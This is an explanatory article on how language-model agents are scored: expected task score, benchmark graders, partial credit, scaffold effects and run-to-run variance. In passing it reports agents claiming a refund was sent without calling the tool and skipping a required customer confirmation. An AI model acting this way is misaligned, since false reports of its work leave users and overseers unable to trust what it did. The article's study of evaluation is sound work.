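# Measuring language-model agents by task success: expected scores, open-ended tasks, and weak and strong models

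## What an agent's expected task score means

A language-model agent is a language model together with a program that lets it take actions over many steps, such as searching files, calling software tools or writing to a customer. Developers and researchers usually measure an agent by giving it a set of tasks, checking whether each attempt met the task's success criterion, and averaging the results. That average estimates the agent's expected task score, which is the mean score it would get over a chosen distribution of tasks and over the randomness in its own behaviour. Leaderboards and research papers report these averages, and people use them to rank models and decide which to deploy. Whether an average is suitable for those purposes depends on what is being averaged.

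### One refund, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes tasks in which a language model plays a customer of an online shop. In one task, the customer wants to return a steel water bottle that cost $54.04 and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the customer has to choose, and will take whichever option saves more money after hearing both amounts.

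The environment is the shop's database, the tools that read and change it, and the simulated customer. The agent sees only what the tools return and what the customer writes, never the whole database. One attempt at the task is a run, and the full record of the run (messages, tool calls, results) is its trajectory. The success criterion is that the final database matches the single correct one, with the bottle marked for return and nothing else changed, and that the agent's messages contain both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. The grader is a short program that applies these two checks and multiplies the results, so the run scores 1 if both hold and 0 otherwise.

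The check on the database matters because an agent can write that a refund is on its way without having called the refund tool. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a benchmark of 555 business tasks from Salesforce, gives that example and documents a subtler one, in which an agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. The agent's reply, its tool calls and their order all passed inspection. The error showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 instead of 155.

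The remaining part is the policy, which gives the probability of each possible next action based on what the agent has seen so far. After the first message, a policy might assign probability 0.9 to looking up the order and 0.1 to asking for the customer's postcode. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the policy's probabilities for each action and the environment's probabilities for each response. In the shop, the database responds the same way every time, but the customer's wording and the agent's both vary, so the same agent can handle a refund correctly on one attempt and get the same refund wrong on another.

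### The definition

The expected task score of a policy π is

J(π) = E[ R(x, τ) ], with x ~ D and τ ~ π(· | x).

Here x is a task, and D is the task distribution, which sets how often each task comes up. τ is a trajectory, and τ ~ π(· | x) means that the trajectory comes from running the policy on task x in its environment. R(x, τ) is the task score the grader gives that trajectory. E is the expected value, which is the average weighted by probability. The formula averages the score first over the possible trajectories on each task, then over tasks.

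With a binary score the inner average is easy to read. If the policy succeeds on a task with probability p, its expected score there is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which is p. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) writes down the same double average and draws the same conclusion, that with binary outcomes it is the expected success rate. Nothing in the definition requires a binary score, though. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, lets R take any value from 0 to 1 and treats success or failure as a special case. For a finite list of tasks with weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, and success probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the whole formula shrinks to

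J(π) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Nobody observes J(π) itself, since a finite number of runs yields only an estimate.

The quantity comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to the field, also writes it as J and calls it the expected return. The return is the total reward over a trajectory, and the central problem of reinforcement learning is to find the policy that maximizes its expected value. Evaluation uses the same formula but keeps the policy fixed and only measures J.

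### Why the score comes at the end, without discounting

In reinforcement learning generally, rewards can arrive at every step, and many formulations discount them by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. OpenAI gives two reasons for discounting: cash now is better than cash later, and an infinite sum of undiscounted rewards may not converge to a finite number.

Agent benchmarks mostly do neither of these things. They give each run a single score after it stops. Many routes lead to a correct refund, and it is hard to tell how much a single lookup or question contributed before the outcome is known. Points for intermediate steps could also go to an agent that looked up the order, quoted the rules and asked for confirmation but never issued the refund. A score given at the end can still depend on earlier steps. The grader in Banerjee and colleagues' benchmark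 inspects the whole trajectory after the run is over, so a forbidden tool call fails the run even if the database ends up correct. This is why R takes the trajectory as its argument and not just the final state.

Every run has a last step, so the sum of rewards is finite without discounting. Discounting would also change what the score means. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that an undiscounted reward of 1 or 0 at the end has an expected value equal to the probability of meeting the objective. With discounting, early success counts for more than late success. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99. An agent that always succeeds but needs 100 steps scores 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An agent that succeeds half the time, in 20 steps, scores 0.5 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.41. The second agent gets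 the higher discounted score, although the first completes every task.

Much of the training of language-model agents follows the same convention. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes training in which the agent receives rewards only at the end of an episode and the discount factor is typically set to 1. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, point out that much of the classical theory does not cover a discount factor of 1, because most convergence proofs assume a factor below 1.

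Without discounting, the score doesn't reflect how quickly an agent succeeds. An agent with an undiscounted reward at the goal has no incentive to get there sooner, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes of a navigation task. Benchmark designers account for time in other ways. Banerjee and colleagues stop a conversation after 30 turns and a task after 1,200 seconds, and they report cost and waiting time in separate columns. The limits act as a very crude discount, giving full credit up to the cut-off and usually none after it.

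### The policy is more than the model

A leaderboard score describes the whole agent, even when the entry is listed under the model's name. The policy π is whatever turns the history of a run into the next action, and the language model is only one part of it. The scaffold, the program around the model, decides which tools the model can call, how much of the history it sees, what happens after an error and when to stop. Sampling settings determine how the model picks among possible continuations. A budget caps its tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), its turns or its time. Changing any of these can change the probabilities of the actions, which makes it a different policy with its own J. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

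The effect can be very large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs to repair, with ten complete passes for each configuration. Devstral-2, a model from the French company Mistral, solved 63.5% of the tasks in a minimal scaffold and 34.9% in a more elaborate one. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% and 34.4%, so the gap between the two models was 32 points in the minimal scaffold and half a point in the other. Lowering the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each choice of token, from 1.0 to 0 reduced DeepSWE-preview's score in the minimal scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%. The best and worst of a configuration's ten identical passes were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, so noise cannot account for this 11-point drop or for Devstral-2's 29-point drop between scaffolds.

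Some other examples deserve less weight. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on τ-bench's shop tasks fell from 0.667 to 0.400 after a change of scaffold. That is a difference of four tasks out of fifteen, and rerunning another model under identical settings changed its score by two tasks.

However, some evidence suggests that the choice of scaffold can have little effect on accuracy. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three models in three scaffolds on a harder set of coding tasks. For two of the models, accuracy barely changed between scaffolds, and the only statistically significant difference among the six pairwise comparisons was 1.7 points. The third model lost 5.8 to 7.5 points in one of the scaffolds. Token use varied more. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. *The Scaffold Effect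 in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found much the same pattern, with gaps of 0 to 8 points in pass rate and up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task. Some of this apparent robustness probably depends on generous token budgets. If one scaffold needs twice the tokens for the same result, a tight token cap will lower its score relative to the other's.

It seems that the scaffold sometimes matters enormously and sometimes hardly at all, and that nobody can tell which from a single published score. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measures how this affects rankings, using data from 22 benchmarks. Its reliability coefficient runs from 0, where a ranking is all noise, to 1, where it reflects only lasting differences. The coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, each a model in a given scaffold, but between 0.148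 and 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. A benchmark that is good for choosing a system can therefore still be poor for judging the model inside it.

### The same policy on a different mix of tasks

J also depends on the task distribution. Suppose a shop's agent always cancels orders correctly, handles refunds correctly half the time, and never resolves disputes over several orders, so its success probabilities are 1, 0.5 and 0. With equal weights, the expected score is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. If half of all requests are cancellations and a quarter fall into each of the other kinds, the score rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.625, although the agent has not improved. If disputes make up half the requests instead, with a quarter for each of the others, the same agent gets 0.375.

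Benchmark authors often publish a list of tasks and average over it with equal weights, so D is whatever the list happens to contain. Sometimes they choose the weights deliberately. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, sorts its 228 software tasks into 79 families and reduces the weight of large families when it fits its statistical model. Otherwise, a family with many similar tasks would affect the result more merely because it contained more tasks.

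In real data, the mix of tasks can decide which agent scores highest. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash led Banerjee and colleagues' ranking with 83.6% overall across nine areas, including 91.6% on retail tasks and 63.2% on customer support. Muse Glimmer 30B came twelfth, with 71.6% on retail but 68.0% on customer support, the best support score of the sixteen systems. If a company had only retail and support requests, the two would tie when support made up about 81% of the work, and Muse Glimmer would be the better choice above that share. However, its support lead is only six tasks out of 125 in a single pass, which is too little evidence to base a purchase on. The overall score is a useful guide for a company only if its work resembles the benchmark's mix of tasks.

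### Training reward, evaluation score and usefulness

Three different quantities go by names like "reward", "score" and "success", and they come apart in practice.

The training reward is the number that a learning algorithm is designed to increase, and it often includes more than task completion. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weighted sum in which completion is the main component and others include adherence to a style guide or the use of particular tools. If completion has weight 0.8 and style 0.2, an agent that finishes half its tasks and always ignores the style guide earns 0.4 on average. If the agent then learns to follow the style guide but still finishes only half its tasks, its average reward rises by half, to 0.6, with no change in its success rate.

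In the definition of J, R is the evaluation score, which measures a policy without changing it. Banerjee and colleagues call theirs "a benchmark score, not a training signal". *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) also distinguishes a benchmark's binary outcome from the cumulative return that standard training methods estimate. The evaluation score and the training signal can be the same, as when developers train directly on whether the task succeeded. Even then, the test tasks usually differ from the training tasks, because success on the training tasks would be weak evidence of success on new ones.

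Usefulness is what the work is worth to the person who wanted it done, and a score can overstate or understate it. Yao and colleagues concede that a run can earn full marks without being a real success. For example, the agent might issue the return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's rules but leaves no trace in the final database. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking test after it found a loophole in the airline's rules and came up with a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had foreseen.

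Even with a perfect grader, a success rate doesn't measure how much each outcome matters. Suppose a correct refund saves a shop $5 in staff time, a request left undone costs $1, and a refund to the wrong account costs $50. One agent gets 90% of refunds right and sends the other 10% to the wrong account. A second gets 80% right and passes the rest to a human. The first agent has the higher success rate, but it loses the shop an average of 50 cents per request, while the second saves $3.80.

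Runs that score 0 can fail in different ways. Some of Banerjee and colleagues' tasks come with explicit prohibitions, such as tools the agent must not call or records it must not touch. Across sixteen systems, 876 runs on those tasks failed, and each scored 0. The agent violated a prohibition in 232 of these runs. In the other 644, it obeyed every prohibition but failed to meet some other requirement.

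## Automatically scored benchmarks: binary and graded success

The people who design the grader decide whether all of those failed runs should get the same 0. They choose what evidence the grader reads, what it compares the evidence with, and how it combines several comparisons into one number. The rest of the procedure is much the same across benchmarks. A script puts the environment into a known starting state, and the agent works until it stops or runs out of steps. The script then collects the evidence, such as a file, a database table or the agent's last message, checks it against what the designers stored in advance, and records a score.

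### Tests for a software repair

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turns 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects into tasks. In each case, someone had reported a bug or asked for a feature, and a programmer had later contributed a fix with new tests. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch, which is a list of line edits.

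Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests before and after applying the human fix and kept two groups. Fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and passed on the fixed code, so they show whether a patch fixes the problem. Pass-to-pass tests passed both times, so they show whether a patch breaks something that used to work.

To grade a run, a script restores the old code, installs it, adds the tests and applies the agent's patch. If the patch doesn't apply, the script tries to repair its formatting, and the run scores 0 if the patch still doesn't apply. The script then runs the tests and reads each result from the log, counting any missing test as failed. The run scores 1 if every test in both groups passes, and 0 otherwise.

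The share of tests passed would be a very poor score here. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so a patch that only adds a blank line would pass 51 of the 52 tests and score 98% without fixing the bug. Counting only the fail-to-pass tests wouldn't help much, since about 60% of the tasks have just one and would still be scored as pass or fail.

Jimenez and colleagues separately tabulate intermediate outcomes, such as a patch that fixes the bug but breaks another feature. With the models of 2023, most unsuccessful patches did not make any fail-to-pass test pass, and 60% to 70% of those had no effect on any test. The binary score therefore missed little partial progress at the time, but it may miss more with stronger agents.

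*BC-Bench* (Sun and Hansen, 2026) applies the same design to 101 repairs of Microsoft's business software. In a second set of tasks, the agent instead sees the finished repair and has to write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. GitHub Copilot running Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 65.1% of the repairs and 60.4% of the test-writing tasks.

The two benchmarks differ in how they handle attempts that end without a submission. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that SWE-bench counts any attempt that produces no valid patch as a failure. Sun and Hansen instead rerun attempts that end without a submission, including those in which the agent never finishes, until the agent submits something. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and never finishes the other 10. It scores 60% under SWE-bench's rule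 and, if the reruns succeed as often as the other attempts, about 67% under Sun and Hansen's.

### Checks on a database, a website or a computer

Code can be repaired correctly in many ways, so SWE-bench tests how the repaired code behaves. The refund tasks in τ-bench have only one correct final database, so the grader can compare all of it. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes how the grader computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for the tables that an agent can change and checks that the hashes match those of the target. Lookups and the wording of the conversation don't affect this check, but a refund to the wrong card changes the hash and scores 0.

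Most of the effort goes into writing the tasks. If an instruction didn't specify which card the customer prefers, the simulated customer might name a different one each time, and a valid refund could fail to match the target. Yao and colleagues therefore ran an agent on each draft, read the trajectory and rewrote the instruction until they were sure no ambiguity remained. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those with few or no successes. *T1-Bench* (2026) also combines a simulated customer, working tools and fixed data.

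Many tasks on websites have more than one acceptable end state, so the grader checks only the parts that matter. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2023) has 812 tasks set on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system. When the task is a question, the agent's answer must match a stored answer exactly, contain certain words, or be judged equivalent to the stored answer by a language model, depending on the task. When the task is an action, a short program finds the relevant page or record and looks for required content. For example, one task is to post a question about whether one needs a car in New York. The program opens the newest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC". The agent can create the post by any sequence of clicks, but a post asking about "a car in New York City" would fail.

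Researchers still use these tasks. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), for example, uses a release with audited tasks and reference answers. A successor, *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), has 300 tasks for 20 sites. Each task has a small set of criteria, some about the outcome and some about actions the agent must have taken, and a run succeeds only if it meets all of them. The best two agents, one running GPT 6.1 Sol and the other Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 62.3% of the tasks. The new benchmark also resets every site before each task. In the original, an agent's changes stayed in place and could affect later tasks.

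*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did much the same for a whole desktop computer, with 369 tasks and 134 different evaluation functions. For each task, one function fetches evidence from the machine after the run and another tests it. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the first function retrieves the browser's cookie data and the second checks whether Amazon's are gone. Writing and checking the evaluation for each task took about two hours. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the agent earns the point for those by declaring failure.

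An agent's score can depend on whether the scoring script saves its work before checking it. OSWorld's script can save open files before inspecting them, and the script in *OpenComputer* (2026), a newer benchmark of desktop tasks, also attempts a final save. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual interface components, requires the agent to commit the change itself, by clicking "Save" or "Apply" where the task needs it. An agent that never saves could do well under the first rule and badly under the second. Saving on the agent's behalf is reasonable if a person will be at the computer afterwards, but misleading otherwise.

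### Credit for part of the task

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated shop with 1.18 million products, in which the agent has to buy one item that fits a customer's request. They score the purchase with a formula:

score = T × (attributes met + options met + P) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1).

P is 1 if the price is within the customer's limit and 0 if it isn't. T is a text-matching factor that lowers the score when the agent buys an obviously different type of product. Suppose the customer wants waterproof sneakers with soft soles, in black and blue, for less than $90. The request contains two attributes, one option and a price limit. A waterproof black-and-blue pair for $80 with hard soles meets three of the four conditions and scores 0.75.

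The best agent averaged 62.4 out of 100 but met the whole request only 28.7% of the time. Human experts averaged 82.1 and succeeded 59.6% of the time. I think the results of a crude rule are more revealing. It searches for the customer's exact words and buys the first result without choosing a size or colour, and it averaged 45.6 and succeeded 9.6% of the time.

A graded average like these mixes two quantities. If s is the share of runs with a full score, and m is the average score of all the other runs, then

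mean score = s + (1 − s) × m.

For the best WebShop agent, m is (0.624 − 0.287) / (1 − 0.287), or about 0.47. For the crude rule, it is about 0.40. The agent's failures were only slightly better than the rule's, and most of its lead came from complete successes.

OpenComputer uses a simpler fraction, the number of checks passed divided by the number of checks, and also reports a success rate. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, wanted to reward partial work while keeping a strong incentive to finish. Their 175 tasks take place in a simulated software company, and each has checkpoints worth a certain number of points. The score is

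partial score = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × F,

where F is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 if it didn't. With five points available, an agent that earns four of them scores 0.4, and the fifth point takes it to 1. The best agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%. By the same arithmetic as before, its unfinished runs averaged about 0.13, which means that they earned roughly a quarter of the points.

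Checkpoints are now common for long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and averages 27 checkpoints per task. The strongest agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8%.

A benchmark can also convert a graded score into a binary one. *AgencyBench* (2026) scores each task from 0 to 10 and counts 60% or more as a pass. The table compares the scoring rules on a task with five equally weighted checks.

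| Checks passed | All must pass | Share passed | TheAgentCompany's formula | Pass at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A run that passes four of the five checks can therefore score anywhere from 0 to 1, and "success" in a results table could mean the score in either the second column or the last.

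### Scores relative to people or to a reference solution

Some tasks have no endpoint. A model that predicts house prices can always be a little more accurate, so benchmark designers need something to compare it with.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build predictive models. The agent submits predictions for data whose answers it hasn't seen. The grader scores them with the competition's measure of accuracy, ranks the result against the human entrants, and awards a medal under rules based on Kaggle's. In a competition with 2,000 teams, the top 14 places earn gold, the rest of the top 100 earn silver, and the rest of the top 200 earn bronze. The main reported figure is the share of attempts that earn any medal.

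That makes it a binary score whose threshold depends on who entered. If the medal cutoff is 200th place, an agent that moves from 1,500th to 201st gains nothing. In a competition with fewer than 100 teams, the top 40% earn at least a bronze, so a medal requires beating only about 60% of the field.

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), from METR, keeps the whole scale. The agent receives a research-engineering problem with a working but mediocre solution and tries to improve it. The score is

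normalized score = (agent's result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result),

where the reference result comes from a strong solution by the designers. A score of 0 means no improvement on the start and 1 means parity with the reference. Better solutions can score above 1.

Suppose a program takes 300 seconds at the start and 100 seconds in the reference solution, and the agent gets it down to 200. The formula gives (200 − 300) / (100 − 300), or 0.5. RE-Bench uses the logarithm of running time for its speed tasks, which would give the same result a score of 0.37, because going from 200 to 100 seconds is a larger proportional improvement than going from 300 to 200. Both versions are defensible. Normalization makes it possible to average results in seconds with results in other units, but it gives the gap between start and reference the same weight on every task, though some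 gaps may matter more than others.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose one agent scores 1 on half its runs and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.5 on every run. Both have an expected score of 0.5, but the first has a success rate of 50% and the second 0%.

A shop that wants refunds processed without supervision should prefer the first agent, because a half-processed refund leaves the customer without the money. A programmer with thorough tests should prefer it too, because they can use the tests to find the bad runs, discard them and try again. The second agent never produces a finished result, however often it runs. Retrying the first agent helps only if its failures are partly a matter of luck, and is useless if it fails on the same half of the tasks every time.

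The second agent is more attractive to somebody who expects to finish the work personally. Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to write a report from scratch and 10 minutes to read whatever the agent produced. With the first agent, the analyst reads for 10 minutes and then, half the time, writes for 60, which averages 40 minutes. With the second, the analyst always reads for 10 minutes and spends 30 completing the report. That also takes 40 minutes, but the total is the same every time, and the analyst may well value that predictability.

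However, this assumes that a score of 0.5 means half the labour, which isn't guaranteed with any grader. If sorting out a half-finished report takes another 20 minutes, the second agent saves no time. But if the first agent's failures look convincing enough for the analyst to miss them, it could be by far the worse choice.

Developers want graded scores for a different reason. When agents are weak relative to the tasks, nearly all of them get a binary score of 0. *OSWorld 2.0* cites this problem as its reason for moving away from pass-or-fail scoring, which gives the same score to an agent that makes no meaningful progress and one that does most of the work but misses a final verification step. None of the models it compared by task length completed any of its longest tasks, those above 163 minutes, so success rates on those tasks can't show which models are getting closer.

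But an agent can have a high average partial score and still finish few tasks. Suppose each task has 27 checkpoints, and an agent has a 95% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Its average partial score would be 0.95, but it would complete only 0.95²⁷, or 25%, of its tasks. If the chance rose to 99%, the average partial score would rise only from 0.95 to 0.99, while the completion rate would rise from 25% to 76%. The average partial score therefore greatly understates the improvement for anyone who needs finished work.

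Real failures are not independent. If the best agent in OSWorld 2.0 had passed each checkpoint independently with a 54.8% chance, it would have completed almost none of its tasks, but it completed a fifth of them. Its failures must be concentrated in some tasks, which helps a user who can find out which ones.

A success rate seems the better main figure for deciding whether to give an agent a task, while a partial score is more useful for finding out what is going wrong. There is little reason to publish only one, since neither can be worked out from the other. The two measures can also rank models differently, as they did for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in OSWorld 2.0.

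### Who decides what a step is worth?

Partial credit requires weights, and no experiment can establish the right ones. For example, a refund task might have three checkpoints: finding the order, getting the customer's confirmation and issuing the refund. A cautious agent finds the order and gets confirmation but never issues the refund. A hasty agent finds the order and issues the refund without asking. With equal weights, both score 0.67. If the refund is worth 0.8 and the other steps 0.1 each, the cautious agent scores 0.2 and the hasty one 0.9. If confirmation is worth 0.6, the refund 0.3 and finding the order 0.1, the cautious agent scores 0.7 and the hasty one 0.4. Only the weights differ between these cases. Choosing them means judging how bad it is to leave a customer waiting compared with moving money without permission, and a shop and its customers could reasonably disagree about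 that.

Choosing equal weights is also a judgement. In WebShop's formula, the price limit counts as much as one attribute, so sneakers that cost $500 but otherwise fit the request score the same 0.75 as the pair with hard soles, although most customers would not consider the two equally good. In a simple fraction like OpenComputer's, the weights also depend on how finely the designers divide the task. If they split one requirement into three checks, it counts three times as much.

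Xu and colleagues assign points according to each checkpoint's significance for the whole task, and OSWorld 2.0's task reviewers check that the weights are balanced. These precautions are sensible, but judgments of significance and balance still depend on what the person making them cares about. Weights based on how long each step takes a person would be less arbitrary and would suit a user who wants to save labour, but they would be a poor fit for tasks where a ten-second mistake can cost thousands of dollars.

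A binary score avoids weighting the steps, but someone still has to decide which conditions are compulsory. SWE-bench gives a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one minor feature the same score as a patch that does nothing. A maintainer might accept the first patch and repair the feature by hand.

### Valid routes that lose points

Milestones usually reflect how the designer would do the task, but an agent may do it another way. One WebArena-Pro task is to create a file with news about a client meeting. Its four criteria include that the agent viewed a certain chat history and that it typed "Client Meeting Update" as the name of a new file. Suppose an agent writes the file elsewhere and uploads it with the right name and contents. The user has the file they wanted, but the agent fails the naming criterion because it never typed the name into the site.

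Kerboua and colleagues partly address this. When an automatic check fails, a language model reads the trajectory and can recognize an unexpected solution, unless the criterion has an unambiguous expected result. This helps when the check was too narrow, but less when the criterion itself specifies the wrong requirement, because a model that applies it literally will also reject the upload. A wrongly failed criterion can also cause further failures, since any criterion that depends on it fails automatically.

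Several of the checkpoint programs in TheAgentCompany similarly read the agent's browsing history or sequence of actions. An agent that gets the same information through a programming interface leaves no browsing history. Such checks could systematically disadvantage some models, because models differ a lot in how they work. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, programming interfaces and direct file operations, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to those methods and 37% to the graphical interface. GPT-5.5 would probably lose more points than Claude Opus 4.7 on a milestone that required certain clicks, even if its results were just as good.

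OSWorld 2.0 avoids part of the problem by comparing the final state with all the checkpoints and ignoring the order in which the agent reached them. Final-state checks can still be too narrow if the designer thought of only one good ending. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend that the target include every final state that counts as success. That is feasible for a refund but very hard for a slide presentation. Tests of code have the same weakness, and designers sometimes drop the affected tasks. Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose tests call functions introduced by the human fix, since an agent could not guess the names. Sun and Hansen removed tasks whose tests require the exact wording of a new error message.

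A grader should still check an agent's steps when they are part of what the user asked for, such as getting the customer's confirmation of a refund. It should not require a particular method of finding the order, because the order number is as acceptable as the customer's name. Designers can only tell which steps to require if they know why each one was included.

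## Repeated runs: how precisely the expected score is known

Even with a perfect grader, an agent's benchmark score depends partly on luck. The agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and it might have scored higher or lower on a different set of equally reasonable tasks. A published score is therefore only an estimate of J(π), and a two-point lead is hard to interpret without knowing how far off the estimates could be.

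Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied standard experimental statistics to language-model benchmarks. Researchers had usually printed the highest score in bold without testing whether chance could explain the lead. Miller treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger, hypothetical population of similar tasks. The article deals mostly with question answering, but the mathematics also applies to agents.

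### Two kinds of luck

Suppose a benchmark has N tasks and the agent attempts each one m times. Let Xᵢⱼ be 1 if run j on task i succeeds and 0 if it fails. The estimate of the expected score is

Ĵ = (1 / Nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ,

which is simply the share of all runs that succeed. If pᵢ is the agent's success probability on task i, and the runs are independent, the variance of the estimate is

Var(Ĵ) = Var(pᵢ) / N + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / (Nm).

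The first term comes from differences between tasks. Some are easier for the agent than others, so a list of N tasks may happen to contain too many easy ones. The second term comes from randomness within a task. A single run with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5.

More tasks reduce both terms, but more runs per task reduce only the within-task variance. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the between-task variance 1/12 and the within-task variance 1/6. Two runs per task instead of one cut the total variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

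A developer who wants to know whether a change raised the score on these 500 tasks needs only the second term, because the tasks are fixed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this case to a driving theory test whose questions are all published in advance. Most people who read a benchmark score want to know how the agent will do on tasks that aren't on the list, so they need both terms.

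The standard error is the square root of the variance. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. The 1.96 is correct if the estimate follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this method works for benchmarks with thousands of tasks but usually understates the uncertainty with fewer than a few hundred. For example, an agent that solves all 20 tasks in a benchmark gets a standard error of 0, although an agent with a success probability of 0.85 on every task would also solve all 20 about 4% of the time.

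A more common mistake is to treat all Nm runs as if each were a separate task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times on each of the 165 questions in the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. GPT-4o with web search succeeded in 22.7% of its runs on the 53 easiest questions. Treating those 3,392 runs as independent would give an interval of ±1.4 points. The correct interval for new questions is ±8.7 points, because the runs cover only 53 questions. One formula in the paper contains this mistake, but the results table gives the correct interval.

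### The same agents, ten times over

The scaffold comparison by Bjarnason and colleagues was also a large study of run-to-run variation. It covered twelve configurations, with two temperature settings for each pairing of model and scaffold. Ten runs of each configuration on the 500 tasks produced 60,000 trajectories.

The standard deviation of a configuration's ten scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between best and worst passes are about as large as expected, since ten random draws typically span about three standard deviations. At the median standard deviation, two single passes by the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that many papers report improvements of that size after one pass.

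Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between runs, although the model then always picks its most probable next token and in theory every repetition should be identical. The standard deviation was no lower in any of the six combinations of model and scaffold, and in four of them it was higher. Standard deviations based on ten scores are too imprecise to show that temperature 0 increases the variation, but it clearly doesn't make the results repeatable. The likely reason is that servers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group and divide the calculations, and a tiny difference can decide between two tokens that are almost tied.

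Once one token differs, everything after it can differ too. For DeepSWE-preview in the minimal scaffold, the median position of the first difference between two runs was the 5th token at its usual temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. Two runs at temperature 0 on a bug in the web framework Django shared their first 93 tokens. In one, the agent then searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Many early differences are probably changes of wording that don't affect the result, so the timing of the first difference is a poor guide to how much the outcomes vary.

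Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, even where doing so does reduce it. Suppose an agent's success probabilities on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the agent would always get a question right if its probability of success had been above 0.5, and always get it wrong otherwise. The within-task variance would disappear, but the between-task variance would triple, from 1/12 to 1/4. The score from a single run per question would be no more precise than before, and repeated runs would no longer improve it. Lowering the temperature can also change the agent being measured, as DeepSWE-preview's 11-point drop shows.

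### From these tasks to new ones

DeepSWE-preview's results in the more elaborate scaffold give an estimate of both variances. Its mean score was 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between complete passes. On a fixed list of N tasks, the variance of a pass's score is the within-task variance divided by N, so the within-task variance is about 500 × 0.015², or 0.11. With binary scores, the within-task and between-task variances add up to J(1 − J), which is 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.23. The between-task variance is therefore about 0.11.

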